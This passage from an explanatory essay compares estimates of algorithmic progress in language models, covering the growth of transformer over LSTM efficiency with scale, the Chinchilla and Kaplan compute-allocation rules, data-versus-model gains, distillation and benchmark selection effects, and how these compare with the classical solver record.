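The small difference between the exponents has a large effect. Halving the excess loss takes about 31,000 times as much computation with an LSTM and about 1,700 times as much with a transformer. The transformer's advantage grew from 7.9-fold at an excess loss of 3.4 to 29-fold at 2.5.

The gain grows here for the same reason that it depends on problem size in classical algorithms. If *n* is 1 divided by the excess loss, so that a larger *n* means a harder target, the LSTM needs computation proportional to *n*^14.9 and the transformer *n*^10.8. When an old method takes *n*^*a* steps and a new one takes *n*^*b*, the formula given earlier shows that the gain grows as *C*^((*a* − *b*)/*b*), which here is about *C*^0.39. Each tenfold increase in computation therefore multiplies the transformer's advantage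 by about 2.4, even if nobody improves the transformer.

Older methods can outperform newer ones at small scales. *Algorithmic progress in language models* notes that LSTMs can be more efficient than transformers there, much as the quadratic sieve is faster than the number field sieve on shorter numbers.

A second gain that depends on scale comes from how developers divide computation between a larger model and more text. Under an early rule, named after Kaplan, developers with ten times as much computation would train a model about 5.4 times as large on 1.9 times as much text. The later Chinchilla rule increases both by a factor of about 3.2. The rules perform similarly at the scales for which Kaplan and colleagues had data, but diverge beyond that range.

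Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated these results to a typical large training run of 2023, with about 10²² operations:

| Change | Gain |
|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer, with the early rule | 352 |
| Chinchilla rule | 3.7 |
| All other changes they counted | 2.6 |
| Total | 3,360 |

The first two rows account for 88 percent of the gain on a log scale. For a run of 10¹⁶ operations, the total gain might be only about 20-fold. Over the eleven years from 2012 to 2023, the small run would have gained 31 percent a year and the large one 109 percent. A developer with a small budget would have gained less from algorithms than from a decade of Moore's law, assuming a doubling every two years.

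The largest totals depend on extrapolating far beyond the experiments, which used models with at most 29 million parameters. Epoch AI objects to extending such results over five orders of magnitude. If the gap between the two exponents were 25 percent smaller or larger, the total would range from 485 to 35,860, even with the measured loss at 10¹⁶ operations held fixed. Better settings for the LSTM might also narrow the gap, since researchers have put far more effort into tuning transformers.

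Gundlach and colleagues say their total is within a factor of 6.5 of the earlier estimate of 22,000. But that estimate covers only 2014 to 2023. At the same eight-month halving time, the eleven years from 2012 would give about 93,000, which leaves a gap of a factor of about 28. Better data and improvements they did not test may explain part of the gap.

#### The choice of an old method

If gains depend on scale, the measured rate of progress also depends on which older method is used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues consider a transformer with a *mixture of experts*, a design that uses only some parts of the network for each piece of text. As training runs grow, its advantage over the LSTM rises by about 63 percent a year. They assume the same model has a constant twofold advantage over an ordinary transformer, so its yearly progress by that comparison is zero.

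Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues that this constant factor of 2 is wrong. It cites one study that found a 7-fold advantage for mixtures of experts at 10²² operations and another that found a 20-fold advantage at 10²⁰, and in both the advantage grew with scale. If so, even more of the recorded progress depends on larger training runs.

Scale dependence also undermines the usual formula for effective compute. If the efficiency factor rises with computation, a gain measured on small models won't necessarily be the same on large ones, and the historical rate may not continue when computation stops growing. Using figures from the first version of Gundlach and colleagues' study, Forethought calculates that efficiency doubled about every 7 months from 2017 to 2025 with computation growing as it actually did, but only every 13 months with computation held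 at 10¹⁸ operations. Nearly all of the gain at constant computation came from replacing the LSTM.

Forethought draws no firm conclusion about the future from this. Progress on fixed hardware may be slower than the record suggests, but today's much larger computers may also allow new kinds of improvement that the record can't show.

### Better data or better models?

In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (September 2026), Patel and Han ran the closest experiment to a time-leap test in this field. They combined model designs and training methods from different years with public text collections from different years, trained the combinations with up to 10¹⁹ operations, and compared them on ten fairly easy tests.

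Between 2019 and 2025, better data cut the computation needed by a factor of 12.0, and better models cut it by a factor of 3.7. Patel and Han call the two gains mostly independent, because adding a fixed effect for each model design and each text collection explains 88 percent of the variation in scores. However, the gains overlap when measured in computation. Multiplied together, they come to 44, but moving from the oldest model and data to the newest cut computation by a factor of 1.57 a year, or about 15 over six years. The interaction is therefore about 0.34 (15/44), far below 1. Whether two gains interact depends on the unit in which they are measured, as in the sorting example at the start.

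This seems to contradict Gundlach and colleagues, who attribute most progress to a change of model, but the two studies differ in their starting point and measure. Patel and Han began with GPT-2, which was already a transformer, so they missed the largest jump. Gundlach and colleagues trained all their models on the same data, so they could not measure the benefit of better data. Measured progress in linear programming also depended on the starting year.

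Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) argued that data was important before this experiment was done. According to Epoch AI, its evidence includes the move from raw web pages to heavily processed and often artificial text, and the large sums developers pay for data. Millidge also sees signs that new training methods and model designs have begun to contribute more than they did between 2022 and 2024.

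Gains from data, by contrast, may shrink as models grow. Patel and Han suspect that careful filtering helps small models most, because poor text does large models little harm. Forethought cites research in which filtering helped at small scales, but with enough computation it was best not to filter at all. So the 12-fold gain from data may not hold for the largest models, and the 3.7-fold gain from models may understate the gain at that scale.

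### Why the estimates disagree

The next table gives the main results as yearly gains. The ranges are not strictly comparable because some are statistical intervals, while the range for the extrapolated experiments comes from changing the exponents by hand.

| Evidence | Period | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image recognition, published results | 2012–2022 | 2.5 | 1.4–8 |
| Text prediction, published models | 2012–2023 | 2.7 | 1.8–6.3 |
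| 38 benchmarks combined | To 2025 | 6 | 1–50 |
| Cheapest models at each level | 2023–2025 | 16–60 | |
| LSTM and transformer experiments, extrapolated | 2012–2023 | 2.1 | 1.8–2.6 |
| Crossed models and data, small scale | 2019–2025 | 1.57 | 1.49–1.65 |

Scale probably explains much of the difference between the last row and the earlier estimates for language models. Patel and Han say they worked at scales where some newer designs have little effect.

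Improvements that work only in large training runs are a poor explanation for the 16- to 60-fold gains. Catch-up progress compares models of equal ability, and the newer ones reach that ability with less computation, so such improvements should help them less. Other causes seem likelier, and these estimates include more of them. MIRI counts *post-training*, the further training that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant or teaches it to reason, while *Algorithmic progress in language models* leaves it out.

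*Distillation*, in which a small model learns from a larger one's output, can also make training seem to need less computation than it does. Epoch AI's example is DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of its teacher's performance with about 3 percent of the training computation. The 3 percent excludes the computation used to train the teacher, just as Stockfish's running time excludes the training of its neural network. Distillation can't explain all of the apparent progress, though, because Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models and still found a 6-fold gain.

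Some of the apparent progress in machine learning may come from fitting models to the tests. In the discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a reader argued that the estimate was too high, partly because developers are more likely to have tuned newer models to benchmarks and because test questions leak into training data over time. Solver developers also tuned their programs on public problems, but a solver that gets faster on those problems must still produce correct answers.

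Similar estimates of algorithmic progress do not necessarily confirm each other. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three that correspond to halving times of 6 to 8 months. One concerns the computation required to predict text, another is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the third comes from the falling price of using open models. The three estimates are of different quantities, so their similarity may be a coincidence.

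The comparisons show how much better new methods are than old ones at a given scale, but not what caused the gains or whether anyone would have found the new methods on slower machines. In the discussion of *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now*, a commenter argued that most of the new algorithms would never have appeared if computing had not become cheaper, because researchers would have run too few experiments to find them. Hanson had raised the same possibility for classical software.

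### What carries over

The methods of the classical studies also work well for machine learning. Testing old and new components in combination, as in a time-leap test, led to two of the most informative results on language models. The transformer's advantage grew with computation, and the gains from models and data overlapped. Both results show why a single efficiency factor can mislead. Researchers who report such a factor should also give the scale of the training run and the old method used for comparison.

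The warnings about selection apply at least as strongly to machine learning. Researchers study published models because they can get data on them, and the estimates that show the fastest progress use only models that set efficiency records. Performance probably improves faster on benchmarks that developers care about than on abilities nobody measures, as Grace expected of speech recognition.

Progress in classical software was a poor guide to how fast AI would improve on its own benchmarks. After 2001, solvers improved by about 12 percent a year in LP and 22 percent in MIP. The central estimates for machine learning in the table above start at 57 percent, and even the extrapolated 31 percent for a small training run of 10¹⁶ operations is higher than either solver rate. Cotra chose halving times of two to three years with the classical record in mind, which correspond to gains of 26 to 41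 percent a year. The newer estimates don't refute her estimate, because it was meant for progress toward transformative AI, where nobody can yet measure the rate.

Even a field's own record can mislead, as LP's did in 2004, so machine learning's recent rate may be no safer to extrapolate.
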